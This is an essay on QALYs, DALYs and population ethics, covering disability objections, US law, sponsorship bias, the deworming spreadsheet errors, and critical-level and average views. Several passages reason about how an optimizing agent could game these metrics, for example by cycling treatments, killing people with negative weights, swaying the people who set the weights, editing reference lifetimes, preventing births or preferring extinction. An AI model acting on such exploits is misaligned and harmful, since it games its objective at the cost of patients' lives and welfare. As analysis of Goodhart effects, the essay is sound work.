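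The philosopher John Harris gave the objection its best-known form in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). Disability lowers the number of QALYs a person could gain from life-saving treatment, so when two people need the same treatment and only one can be treated, the disabled person is left to die. Harris called this "double jeopardy" because the first misfortune, becoming disabled, causes the second. He held that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved, however long or healthy their life would be.

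Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 with a version of the veil of ignorance, the argument that Graham later used for life-years. Someone who has an equal chance of being either patient, and doesn't know which, can expect 9 QALYs (half of 18) if the rule is to save the patient with more QALYs to gain, and 7.5 if the hospital tosses a coin. A self-interested person would therefore choose the first rule.

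This argument works well for disabilities that anyone could acquire later in life, because everyone then has some chance of benefiting from the rule. It is weaker for someone disabled from birth, who never had a chance of being the patient with 18 QALYs. It also assumes that people care only about expected QALYs, but someone who cared most about not being passed over and left to die would reasonably prefer the coin flip.

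### Limits in US law

Congress sided with this objection in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research* gives the relevant text, which bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. The act also bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, from developing such a threshold. Medicare may not use the institute's research in ways that treat extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable than extending someone else's.

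In 2024, the health department went further and barred organisations it funds from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people equal access to care (Code of Federal Regulations, *Value assessment methods*, 2024). The wording refers to life extension, so it leaves room for using QALYs to compare treatments that only improve quality of life.

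In February 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban QALYs from pricing in all federal health programmes, according to Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024), but the bill did not become law. Supporters reintroduced it as the U.S. Congress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), which was still in committee as of June 2026.

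Federal agencies still use QALYs for other decisions. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the health department's current dollar value for a QALY, which its economists use to judge whether regulations are worth their cost. The department can therefore put a price on QALYs when it writes a safety rule, even though it is not allowed to use a QALY threshold to decide whether Medicare should cover a drug.

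### Giving every added year the same value

ICER also publishes an alternative, the equal value of life-years gained. It gives every added year of life the same weight, about 0.85, whoever the patient is. For years that the patient would have lived anyway, it counts improvements in quality just as the QALY does. Both patients in the transplant example score 20 × 0.85 = 17 under this measure.

This answers the disability objection for life extension, but creates new problems. Suppose a dying patient could take one of two drugs, the first giving five more years at a weight of 0.4 and the second giving five years at 0.9. Both score 4.25 under this measure, so it doesn't distinguish five years of severe illness from five good years. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), a campaign group that opposes QALYs, makes the same criticism.

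The score also depends on how the treatment is divided. The first drug scores 4.25. Once the patient has received it, the five years count as years they would live anyway, so a second drug that raises their quality from 0.4 to 0.9 scores another 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Together the two drugs score 6.75, which is more than the 5 QALYs in five years of perfect health. A single drug with the same combined effect scores 4.25.

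A capable optimizer could exploit this by repeatedly giving and withdrawing treatment. If it takes away both drugs, the patient loses five years, which the measure counts as −4.25, and is back at the start. The full cycle adds 2.5 to the optimizer's score without helping anyone. An agent scored on ordinary QALYs can't do this, because taking the drugs away subtracts as many QALYs as giving them added.

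### Who pays for the analysis

Drug companies have a reason to want a low cost per QALY, and they pay for many of the studies that calculate it. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (2006) reviewed 494 studies published up to 2001. Industry-funded studies were more than twice as likely as others to report a cost below $20,000 per QALY, according to *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010).

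In *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (2022), Xie and Zhou found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 8,192 analyses from a registry at Tufts Medical Center, about 30% of them funded by industry. Among analyses in which the treatment cost more and gained QALYs, the industry-funded ones reported a cost per QALY 33% lower than the others. Industry-funded analyses also had about twice the odds of reporting a cost under $50,000 per QALY.

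These comparisons can't show on their own that anyone biased the results, because companies may pay for studies of drugs that they already expect to be good value. Canadian data avoid this problem because they include two analyses of the same drug. When companies applied for public funding of cancer drugs in Canada, an independent panel reworked their calculations. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of these drugs. The companies' estimates averaged $134,241 per QALY, while the panel's low and high estimates averaged $166,382 and $365,018. The company's figure was below the panel's low estimate in 52 cases and above it in 14.

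A company can get a lower cost per QALY without falsifying anything. Trials usually end long before patients die, so someone has to assume how long the benefit lasts. A drug that costs £60,000 and improves a patient's quality-of-life weight by 0.2 costs £30,000 per QALY if the effect lasts ten years and £60,000 if it lasts five. Data from a two-year trial would fit both assumptions.

Independent checking helps, but it takes time. *Inside the ‘Black Box’ of Pharmaceuticalisation* describes how NICE moved to a faster process in which outside academics review the company's analysis. Under the older process, the academics had time to build their own analyses, and companies' results were often more optimistic than the academics' results.

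### QALYs as a goal

NICE asks how many QALYs a treatment would add for people who already exist or will exist anyway. An agent could instead try to maximize the total number of QALYs that anyone ever lives. The two goals lead to the same choices in most of medicine but to different ones in extreme cases, as shown in this table.

| Action | QALYs gained from treatment | All QALYs lived |
|---|---|---|
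| Cure an illness that would lower a patient's weight from 1 to 0.5 for 40 years | +20 | +20 |
| Give a healthy person that illness, then cure it at once | +20 | 0 |
| Kill a patient who has 10 years left at −0.5 | +5 | +5 |
| Bring about the birth of someone who lives 80 years at 0.9 | 0 | +72 |

The objective in the second row, like the Global Fund's tuberculosis formula, makes every new illness an opportunity to earn more. NICE doesn't have this problem in practice because it doesn't cause the diseases it evaluates. Counting all QALYs lived removes the incentive to make people ill but, unlike NICE's question, rewards creating people.

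The ceiling on the weights affects where an optimizer would look for gains. In the earlier example of a steady country of 800,000, 10,000 people are born each year and live to 80. If the average weight is 0.85, the population lives 680,000 QALYs a year. Curing every illness would add 0.15 × 800,000 = 120,000 QALYs a year, after which better health could add no more. Doubling the lifespan would eventually add 680,000 a year, and so would doubling the number of births.

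The QALY formula lets length make up for almost any loss of quality. A thousand years at a weight of 0.1 come to 100 QALYs, while 80 years in perfect health come to 80, so an agent maximizing QALYs would choose the thousand years for its patients. Some people might too, but the time trade-off interviews asked about ten years, and nobody knows whether the answers apply to a thousand.

Negative weights create a more immediate danger. In Britain's older value set, someone with extreme pain, extreme anxiety and some trouble walking has a weight of −0.041, even if they can still wash, dress and carry on with their usual activities. An agent using that set would gain by killing this person, however much they wanted to live, because the weight is based on the answers of strangers who were asked to imagine being in that state. Relieving the pain would score far higher, so the agent would kill people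 only where treatment was impossible or too expensive, but that could still be many people.

Setting every negative weight to zero would remove this incentive. But the agent would then get no credit for raising someone from −0.5 to zero, so it would ignore some of the worst suffering that medicine can treat. The equal value of life-years gained is also flawed because it counts every extra year as 0.85, even if the patient finds that year unbearable.

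An agent with a limited budget can also gain from the deaths of people whose weights are positive. Suppose a patient has a quality weight of 0.5 and needs care that costs £50,000 a year to stay alive, and the same money would produce two QALYs a year elsewhere. Moving the money lets the patient die but raises the total by 1.5 QALYs a year. NICE faces calculations like this whenever it turns down an expensive life-extending drug. NICE only withholds funding, but the formula gives killing the patient the same score as withdrawing the care.

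Counting effects on more people can give a life-extending treatment a negative score. NICE lets companies include a treatment's effect on family carers. Suppose a very ill patient would live another year at a weight of 0.1, and caring for that patient lowers a relative's weight from 0.9 to 0.75. Extending the patient's life then scores 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, because the model assumes that the relative recovers when the patient dies. OHE warns that the new value set could, in extreme cases, interact with this "carer QALY trap". The result might reverse if someone thought to measure the relative's grief and added it to the model.

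Since the weights depend on answers to questions, an agent could also raise its score by persuading ill people to expect less. One EQ-5D question is about problems with "usual activities". Someone who has given up work, sport and seeing friends may truthfully report no problems, because staying at home is now usual. A drug that left patients calm, free of pain and able to walk and wash would give them a weight close to 1 even if it also left them with no interest in anything, since none of the five questions covers loss of interest.

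The agent could also influence the people who set the weights, and there were only 1,200 of them in the UK study. If they all refused to give up any time to avoid illness, every health state would have a weight of 1. In the example country, the total would rise by 120,000 QALYs a year, as much as from curing every illness. An agent scored on QALYs gained from treatment would instead try to convince the interviewees that being ill is terrible, so that each cure counted for more.

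## Disability-adjusted life years

The DALY combines length of life with quality of health, as the QALY does, but it counts losses. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez developed it for the Global Burden of Disease study. According to Bhutta's *Global Burden of Disease 2023* (2025), the study began in 1991 and covered 106 conditions when its first results appeared in 1993. A person's DALYs are the years lost to early death plus the years lived in ill health, with each year of ill health multiplied by a disability weight:

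$$\text{DALYs} = (\text{reference lifetime} - \text{age at death}) + \sum_i w_i t_i$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the disability weight of condition *i* and *t*ᵢ is the number of years lived with it. Disability weights are the reverse of quality weights, so 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as being dead. The reference lifetime is the lifespan the study uses to calculate years lost to early death.

Suppose a man goes blind at 50 and dies at 70. The study's 2015 edition used a reference lifetime of 86.6 years, as Campbell (2025) notes in *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*, so he loses 16.6 years to early death. The 2010 edition gave blindness a weight of 0.195, so his 20 years of blindness add 3.9 years. His total is 20.5 DALYs.

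The study's own calculation differs slightly. For each death, it counts the additional years that a person of that age would live on average under the reference death rates (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*). Someone who dies at 90 still loses a few years, so every death adds to the total. The study also adjusts for people with several conditions by multiplying the shares of health that each condition leaves. Disability weights of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, rather than their sum, 0.5.

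Everyone gets the same reference lifetime, so a death at 40 counts as much in Chad as in Japan. But researchers have to choose how long that lifetime is. The study bases it on the lowest death rates in several populations, while WHO has used 91.9 years, according to Kassebaum, Arora and colleagues (2016) in *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) for 315 diseases and injuries*. About 60 million people die each year, so an agent that edited a table to lower the reference lifetime from 91.9 to 86.6 years could remove up to 318 million DALYs from the world's annual total. That is slightly more than all injuries cause in a year.

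### Deaths and DALYs rank diseases differently

The study's latest estimate is 2.80 billion DALYs worldwide in 2023, of which 1.81 billion came from early death and 0.99 billion from ill health. The figure for early death is much more certain, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 1.78 to 1.84 billion, compared with 0.76 to 1.28 billion for ill health. Like the death count, the total grows with the population. Hay and colleagues report that it rose by 6.1% between 2010 and 2023, although the age-standardised rate fell by 12.6%.

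Counting DALYs instead of deaths changes which diseases look most important. In 2023, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that mostly kills older people, ranked third as a cause of death, and neonatal disorders ranked fifth, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. In DALYs, neonatal disorders ranked second, with 170 million, and COPD was not in the top five. The rankings are not strictly comparable, because deaths are ranked by age-standardised rate and DALYs by total. But we would expect a change in this direction from the formula, because a baby who dies in the first week loses almost the entire reference lifetime, about ten times as much as someone who dies of COPD at 80. Low back pain kills hardly anyone, but it causes more years lost to ill health than any other condition, at 70 million DALYs.

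Dividing the total by cause also allows gaming. Suppose doctors save a 60-year-old from pneumonia, and the patient dies of cancer at 62. The patient has gained two years, but a programme scored only on pneumonia can claim all 26.6 years that are counted as lost when someone dies of pneumonia at 60. It could claim the same 26.6 years by letting the patient die of pneumonia at 60 and recording the cause of death as cancer.

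### Age weights and discounting

The original DALY also weighted years by age and discounted future years at 3% a year. It multiplied each year lost at age *x* by 0.1658*x*e^(−0.04*x*), so a year at 25 counted as about 1.5 years, and a year at 5 or 70 as about 0.7. With both adjustments, a newborn's death counted as about 33 DALYs.

The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson rejected both age weighting and discounting in *Disability-adjusted life years: a critical review* (1997). They saw no good reason to count an illness less because the patient is a child or an old person, or because the illness occurs later. They also argued that measuring the burden of disease and deciding how to spend money are separate tasks that need different information. For example, the DALY does not account for income, although the same disability is usually harder to live with for someone who is poor. They concluded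 that minimizing total DALYs would be an unfair way to allocate resources.

Murray and Arnab Acharya replied in *Understanding DALYs* (1997) that they had left out income on purpose, because similar losses of health should count alike whoever suffers them. They defended age weights partly by arguing that everyone who lives a full life passes through every age, so the weights do not favour one person over another. This is a good answer to the charge of favouritism for people who live a full life, but not for those who die early.

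Their defence of discounting was an argument about optimization. Without discounting, eradicating a disease that causes one DALY a year would eventually avert an unlimited number of DALYs. Any eradication plan with some chance of success would then justify diverting the whole health budget from today's patients. At 3% a year, the same eradication averts only about 33 DALYs. Discounting is a crude solution to a real problem, since it makes a death 100 years from now count about a twentieth as much as a death today.

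The 2010 edition dropped both adjustments. After consulting philosophers and economists, its designers decided that the DALY should measure lost health and not how much society values it. Dropping discounting considerably increased the weight of early deaths relative to later ones. With 3% discounting and no age weights, a newborn's death counts as about 31 DALYs and a death at 70 as 13, a ratio of just over two. Without discounting, they count as 86.6 and 16.6, a ratio of about five.

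### Disability weights

In *The value of DALY life* (1999), Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord criticized the disability weights. The original weights came from panels of health professionals, who were asked how many blind people would have to live an extra year to equal the benefit of 1,000 healthy people living an extra year. They were also asked how many blind people would have to be cured for a year to equal that same benefit. If the weight for blindness is *w*, the answers should be 1,000 ÷ (1 − *w*) and 1,000 ÷ *w*. The original weight of about 0.6 corresponds to 2,500 and 1,667 people.

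Someone who thinks blind people's lives are worth as much as anyone else's would answer 1,000 to the question about extending life. This makes *w* zero, which implies that curing blindness is worthless. As with the QALY, one weight covers both extending life and curing, so the panels had to make their two answers consistent. Arnesen and Nord objected to this requirement on ethical grounds and doubted that the resulting weights reflected what the participants believed.

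The designers replied that the weights measure health, not a person's worth, and they changed the questions for the 2010 edition to reflect this. Joshua Salomon and colleagues asked people in several countries which of two imaginary people was healthier. They then used questions about the benefits of different health programmes to place the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight for blindness fell from 0.594 to 0.195, probably because many people do not think of a blind person as ill.

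The new questions are less offensive, but the objection still applies when someone uses DALYs to decide whom to save. Extending a healthy person's life by 20 years averts 20 DALYs, while doing the same for a blind person averts 20 × (1 − 0.195) = 16.1. Under the older weight it averted only 8.1, so the gap is now much smaller. But the lower weight also reduces the DALYs averted by curing 20 years of blindness, from 11.9 to 3.9.

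### A hundredfold error near the top of the list

Donors can use the cost of averting one DALY to compare very different programmes. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a report funded by the Gates Foundation, estimated that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted. This ranked deworming second among the programmes it rated, after hygiene promotion. In 2011, after months of correspondence, the charity evaluator GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure and found five errors. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* gives a corrected figure of $326.43.

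Nearly all the estimated benefit came from one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet listed 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 as having it, because its author had misread a table. The table gave the number of children at risk, and only 5% of those had the symptom. The author had also applied a number meant for a million children to a group of 208,530. Correcting both errors reduces the share to about 0.23%.

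The disability weight was also wrong. The Global Burden of Disease study's published tables had swapped the weights for two roundworm symptoms, so the spreadsheet used 0.463, almost half as bad as being dead, instead of 0.024. Together, these mistakes overstated the burden of the symptom by a factor of about 1,850. A simple comparison with the official figures would have caught them. The spreadsheet's numbers implied that Latin American children lost 11.2 million DALYs a year to this symptom, whereas the official figure for all roundworm symptoms in the same children was 31,000.

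One of the errors made deworming look worse, by understating how long a symptom of whipworm lasts. But donors are more likely to fund a programme when an error makes it look better, so a donor who always picks the best figure will tend to pick one that overstates the programme's value. This is regressional Goodhart. GiveWell made the same point when discussing the errors, saying that more extreme estimates tend to contain more extreme errors.

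A single bad estimate, which GiveWell chose partly because it looked suspicious, does not show how common such errors are. In a comment on the post, Nick Beckstead gave only a 10% chance that simple errors had thrown off another highly rated estimate by a factor of 100. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a list of ten such estimates would have a 65% chance of containing at least one error that large. An optimizer that searched thousands of programmes would almost certainly find several.

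GiveWell thought the corrected figure understated deworming's cost-effectiveness, partly because the original calculation left out long-term effects, and put its own best estimate at $30 to $80 per DALY. When GiveWell added long-term effects and used lower drug costs, the report's model gave estimates from $77 per DALY in East Asia to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa. A later check published by GiveWell (2013) found a couple more spreadsheet errors. According to the same check, GiveWell recommended deworming mainly because treated children might earn more as adults, a benefit that DALYs leave out.

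### Three reasons to avert DALYs

Better data would not settle how to count DALYs when a policy changes who is born. Campbell considers three possible reasons for wanting to avert DALYs and finds a problem with each.

The most natural reason to avert DALYs is that doing so makes particular people healthier than they would otherwise have been. Campbell calls this the individual improvement justification. It explains why curing a patient is good, but not why some successful public health programmes are. In 2015, the Zika virus spread through Brazil, and many infected women had babies with microcephaly, a condition in which the brain is underdeveloped. One estimate put the loss at about 30 DALYs per case. Health agencies advised couples to delay pregnancy, and a programme in Puerto Rico offered women free contraception.

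A couple who waits and then has a healthy baby might avert 30 DALYs, but they don't make any child healthier, because a child conceived months later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It applies to large policies in general, because they affect when people conceive and with whom. After a century or two, there might be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy.

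The ideal health justification avoids this problem by comparing whole populations. It holds that averting DALYs is good because it brings the world closer to an ideal in which everyone lives to an advanced age without disease or disability. Having a healthy child instead of one with microcephaly then counts as progress. But so does preventing the birth of anyone who would fall short of the ideal, which means nearly everyone, including a person who would live to 80 in almost perfect health.

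Campbell's clearest example is a treatment for infertility, which has a disability weight of 0.011. Suppose that treating one couple averts 5 DALYs. In a country with a life expectancy of 80, their child will on average die 6.6 years short of the 86.6-year reference lifetime, which adds 6.6 DALYs. The treatment therefore counts as harmful, although it is good for the parents and bad for no one.

The assumed 5 DALYs greatly overstate the treatment's benefit. At a disability weight of 0.011, it would take about 455 years of infertility to add up to 5 DALYs. Twenty years of infertility amounts to 0.22 DALYs, or 0.44 if both partners count, so a real treatment would score far worse than the one in the example.

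Health economists sensibly do not count the child's DALYs against a fertility treatment, but the formula itself does not exclude them. An agent told to minimize total DALYs would include them.

Campbell's third option, the simple justification, treats a DALY averted as an extra year of healthy life, whoever lives it. The fertility treatment now scores very well, because the child may live about 80 healthy years. Delaying pregnancy during a Zika outbreak also counts as a gain if it leads to more years of healthy life. But any policy that increases the population can also count as averting DALYs, as if nonexistence were part of the burden of disease. This conflicts with the common view that we should be, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's words, "in favor of making people happy but neutral about making happy people".

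Campbell still thinks the simple justification is best for judging threats to humanity's survival. This matters in practice because a *Lancet* commission plans to measure such threats in DALYs. Under the individual improvement justification, preventing extinction tomorrow would count for a great deal, but preventing it a century from now might not count as helping anyone, since today's policies will change who is alive by then. Under the ideal health justification, extinction might even count as an improvement. The simple justification avoids both results because it counts the healthy years that future people would live. But a metric that counts those years is no longer a gap measure, and an agent pursuing it has a reason to create as many healthy people as possible.

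### When extinction scores better than survival

Under the ideal health justification, an agent would compare the DALYs caused by extinction with those that would accumulate if humanity survived. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, with an average age in the early thirties. If they all died now, each would lose roughly 56 years against a reference lifetime of about 89, for a total of some 460 billion DALYs. If humanity survived, it would lose 2.8 billion DALYs a year at the current rate. After about 165 years, the total would exceed that from extinction, and it would keep growing.

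This assumes that the yearly burden stays the same, that humanity would otherwise survive for more than 165 years, and that people who never exist lose nothing. The exact reference lifetime makes little difference. With 86.6 years, the total burden from survival exceeds that from extinction after about 157 years, and with 91.9 years it takes about 173.

The yearly burden matters more. It has hardly changed since 1990, when it was 2.74 billion DALYs, because population growth and ageing have offset improvements in health. The age-standardised rate, however, has fallen by about 1% a year since 2010. If the total fell at that rate forever, all future DALYs would add up to about 270 billion, and survival would score better than extinction. But the total could not fall forever while people kept dying, because every death adds DALYs. Better health would therefore delay the point at which extinction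 scores better, but only abolishing death could prevent it.

Discounting both sides at more than roughly 0.7% a year reverses the result. If all the years lost to a death count on the day of the death, an endless loss of 2.8 billion DALYs a year is worth 2.8 ÷ *r* billion today at a discount rate *r*. This equals 460 billion when *r* is about 0.6%. The break-even rate rises to about 0.7% if each lost year counts when the person would have lived it.

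At the 3% discount rate that the study used before 2010, with losses counted at death, survival would result in about 93 billion DALYs and extinction in 460 billion. Dropping the discount rate made sense for comparing diseases within a single year, but an agent that minimized undiscounted DALYs over all time would prefer any finite loss now to an endless series of smaller ones.

### People who are never born

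Discounting does not remove the incentive to prevent births, because people who are never born lose no years. The table again uses the steady country of 800,000 people where everyone lives to exactly 80. It assumes they are always healthy and the reference lifetime is 90 years, so each ordinary death adds 10 DALYs. All the years lost to a death are counted at the time the person dies.

| Action | DALYs over all time | DALYs discounted at 3% a year |
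|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | no limit | 3.3 million |
| Prevent all births | 8 million | 3.0 million |
| Kill everyone now | 40 million | 40 million |
| Extend everyone's healthy life to 90 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, preventing births results in fewer DALYs than changing nothing, and this would be true at any discount rate. It also results in fewer DALYs than killing everyone, because the people already alive lose fewer years if they live to 80. Another year of life usually reduces the years lost to early death by about one, and a year of illness adds less than one DALY, so an agent that could prevent births would have little reason to kill most people.

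Very old people are an exception under the study's method of counting lost years. Suppose the reference table gives someone aged 90 another 5.0 years and someone aged 91 another 4.6. Living from 90 to 91 then reduces the years lost to early death by only 0.4. If the person's disability weight is above 0.4, that year adds more DALYs than it removes, so a DALY minimizer would rank death at 90 above death at 91.

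In the real world, preventing births would be one of the easiest ways to score well. *Public health round-up* gives WHO's latest estimate of global life expectancy as 73.3 years in 2023, 18.6 years short of a 91.9-year reference lifetime. Preventing one average birth would therefore avert at least 18.6 DALYs, almost five times as many as curing the blind man in the first example at age 50. The agent would gain most in the poorest countries, where newborns have the shortest life expectancy.

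In the table, extending everyone's healthy life to 90 would reduce the total to zero, even if people kept having children. An agent that could do this would have no reason either to prevent births or to allow them. If people died even one day before their 90th birthday, each birth would again add to the total, so a country with no people would have the best score.

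## When the optimizer can change who exists

QALYs and DALYs often lead health agencies to similar decisions, but they would give opposite incentives to an agent that could change the number of people. The agent could raise total QALYs by creating people and lower total DALYs by preventing births. Moreno-Ternero, Platz and Østerdal (2023) show in *QALYs, DALYs, and HALYs* that the two metrics nevertheless come from one formula and differ in a single number.

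### One formula for both metrics

$$\text{score} = \sum_i (q_i t_i - \alpha r_i)$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the number of years that person *i* lives, *q*ᵢ is the average quality weight of those years and *r*ᵢ is the person's reference lifetime. The number α sets how much the reference lifetime counts. If α is 0, the score is total QALYs. If α is 1, the score is the negative of total DALYs, so a higher score is better. For example, the man who went blind at 50 and died at 70 had 50 + 20 × 0.805 = 66.1 QALYs. Subtracting his reference lifetime of 86.6 years gives −20.5, the negative of his 20.5 DALYs.

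Moreno-Ternero and colleagues prove that a policymaker's rankings satisfy nine proposed rules, called axioms, exactly when they follow this formula for some value of α. One axiom requires that the rankings not depend on which person has which state of health. Under another, separability, people whose health is the same under two options do not affect which option is better. A third excludes states worse than death, so the formula does not cover Britain's negative quality weights.

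The axioms also give an extra year of life the same value for any two people in the same state of health, even if one is 30 and the other is 90. *A new axiomatic approach to the evaluation of population health* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2012) describes a similar axiom as ruling out discrimination by length of life. Someone who accepts the "fair innings" argument would reject such an axiom.

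One further axiom separates QALYs from DALYs. For a person in full health, QALYs ignore the reference lifetime, while DALYs count only the gap between the person's lifetime and the reference. Under DALYs, living 70 healthy years against a reference of 80 is therefore as good as living no years against a reference of 10. Nobody can sensibly accept both axioms, because if the reference is also irrelevant, living no years is equally good against a reference of 10 or 80, and living 70 healthy years against a reference of 80 is then no better than living none.

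However, if the same people exist under every option and their reference lifetimes are fixed, the choice of α does not affect the ranking, because changing α shifts every option's total by the same amount. Suppose two people each have a reference lifetime of 88. One policy gives them 60 and 80 QALYs, and another gives them 75 and 70. The second policy scores higher whether α is 0 (145 to 140) or 1 (−31 to −36).

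The Global Burden of Disease study does not quite meet this condition, because its reference lifetime rises with the age at death. An extra year in poor health at 90 could therefore count as a loss when measured in DALYs, even though it adds QALYs.

### Letting the number of people vary

The model assumes a fixed population size, so using the formula to compare populations of different sizes goes beyond what Moreno-Ternero and colleagues prove. But an optimizer with the formula as its objective would apply it to every option it could find, including options that change who is born.

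Suppose a person would live 80 years at a quality weight of 0.9, against a reference lifetime of 88. Creating this person raises the score by 72 (80 × 0.9) if α is 0, lowers it by 16 (72 − 88) if α is 1, and raises it by 28 (72 − 44) if α is 0.5. An agent that could create any number of such people would fill the world with them if α were 0 or 0.5, and would empty the world if α were 1.

α × *r* therefore acts as a critical level, the lifetime score a new person must exceed for their existence to count as an improvement. When α is 1, nobody can exceed it, because in the model people live no longer than their reference lifetime and no quality weight is above 1. When α is a little lower, better medicine can reverse the agent's policy. With α at 0.9, the critical level is 79.2 QALYs, so the agent would prevent the birth of anyone who would have 72 QALYs. If it then found a way to give everyone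 80 healthy years, it would create as many people as it could.

A change that makes the metric fairer can also backfire. Hougaard and colleagues describe a version of the QALY formula that raises each lifetime to a power, to reflect concern for how health is distributed. With a power of ½, someone who lives 81 healthy years scores 9 and someone who lives 16 scores 4. Nine extra years would raise the second person's score more, so the formula favours giving extra years to people who would otherwise die young. But 81 people who each live one healthy year score 81 in total, compared with 9 for one person who lives 81. An agent that maximized this score and could choose who exists would replace each long life with dozens of very short ones.

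Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies choices between populations of different sizes. Philosophers compare these populations by welfare, meaning how good each life is for the person living it. Welfare includes much more than health, but the table uses QALYs as a stand-in for it.

| Population | Total | Average | Total above a critical level of 44 | Total above a critical level of 88 |
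|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 1 billion people with 80 QALYs each | 80 billion | 80 | 36 billion | −8 billion |
| 10 billion people with 60 QALYs each | 600 billion | 60 | 160 billion | −280 billion |
| 1 trillion people with 1 QALY each | 1 trillion | 1 | −43 trillion | −87 trillion |

Each column ranks a different population first.

### The total view

On the total view, the best population is the one with the most total welfare. According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Henry Sidgwick noticed in 1874 that this could favour a huge population with poor lives. Derek Parfit made the problem famous as the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

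Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* reaches this conclusion in steps. If the population doubles and each life is still more than half as good, total welfare rises, "just as two bottles more than half-full hold more than a bottleful". Suppose we start with 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 80, and repeatedly double the population while cutting everyone's welfare by 40%. After nine steps, there are 5.12 trillion people with a welfare of about 0.8 each, and total welfare is about five times its starting level.

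In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) describes a life barely worth living as one of assembly-line work, potatoes and piped music. Maximizing total QALYs could lead to a worse outcome, because a baby who dies on its first birthday after a healthy year has one QALY. A trillion such babies have a trillion QALYs, more than the 800 billion of 10 billion people who each live 80 years in perfect health.

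### The average view

On the average view, the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that adding a good life makes a population worse whenever that life is below the average. Campbell recounts Parfit's example of a world containing only Adam and Eve, who both have wonderful lives. On the average view, adding a quadrillion people whose lives are almost as good would make this world worse.

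Life expectancy had the same problem when an agent could prevent the births of frail children. If average welfare covers only people alive when it is measured, the agent can also raise it by killing anyone whose welfare is below average. Averaging over whole lives, including the lives of those killed, removes the incentive to kill but not the incentive to prevent births.

The average view can also favour creating people who suffer. In Parfit's Hell Three case, nearly everyone has a life much worse than nothing, and any children would suffer slightly less than their parents. If 1,000 people with a welfare of −50 have 1,000 children at −45, the average rises to −47.5.

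The average view does not fully escape the repugnant conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, point out that something similar happens when a policy adds people to a group it cannot affect, such as everyone who lived in the past. Suppose that group is 1,000 people, each with a welfare of −10. Adding 10 people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding 10,000 people at 1 raises it to 0. The average view therefore prefers adding the 10,000 people, whose lives are barely worth living.

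Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise between the total and average views, in which each additional person counts for less than the one before. The theory multiplies average welfare by 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, with one term per person and *k* between 0 and 1. Arrhenius tests it on a population of one person with a welfare of 100, setting *k* at 0.9. Adding two people at +1 gives a score of about 92, but adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the theory ranks adding one miserable person above adding two who are glad to be alive. Arrhenius calls results like this the sadistic conclusion.

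### Critical levels

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a positive critical level *c* from each person's welfare *u* before adding up:

$$\text{value} = \sum_i (u_i - c)$$

This is the formula for combining QALYs and DALYs, with *c* in place of α × *r*. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because each life barely worth living lowers the total.

However, it also implies the sadistic conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 44 QALYs. Adding 100 people who would each live 40 healthy years changes the total by 100 × (40 − 44) = −400. Adding five people who would each live 20 years at a quality weight of −0.5 changes it by 5 × (−10 − 44) = −270. If an agent maximizing this total had to add one group or the other, it would add the five people whose lives are worse than death.

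Using a critical level can also lower the score when everyone's life improves. Arrhenius describes a case in which people have children who are better off than their parents were and who improve their parents' lives. With the same critical level, ten people at 30 QALYs score −140. If they have ten children and all twenty people end up at 35, the score falls to −180. An agent using this objective in a very poor country could oppose a programme that improved everyone's health but also led to more births.

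Setting the critical level lower makes these cases rarer but brings back something closer to the repugnant conclusion. If the level were 5 QALYs, a large enough population with 6 QALYs each would be better than any given number of people with 80. John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) treats the level as vague, so that creating some people is neither definitely good nor definitely bad. This seems to match what many people think, but an optimizer would still need instructions for those borderline cases.

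### Counting only people who exist anyway

Campbell quotes Jan Narveson's slogan about making people happy instead of making happy people, which suggests leaving new people out of the calculation. Philosophers use the term person-affecting for views like this, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. One simple version counts only the people who will exist whichever option the agent chooses. An agent with this objective would not create a trillion people to raise its score and would gain nothing by preventing births.

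The non-identity problem is much more damaging here than in the Zika example. Large policies eventually change the identity of everyone who is born, so an agent that counted only people who exist under every option would give no weight to anyone in the distant future. It could exhaust the world's farmland to make life slightly easier today, because the people who later starved would not have been born otherwise.

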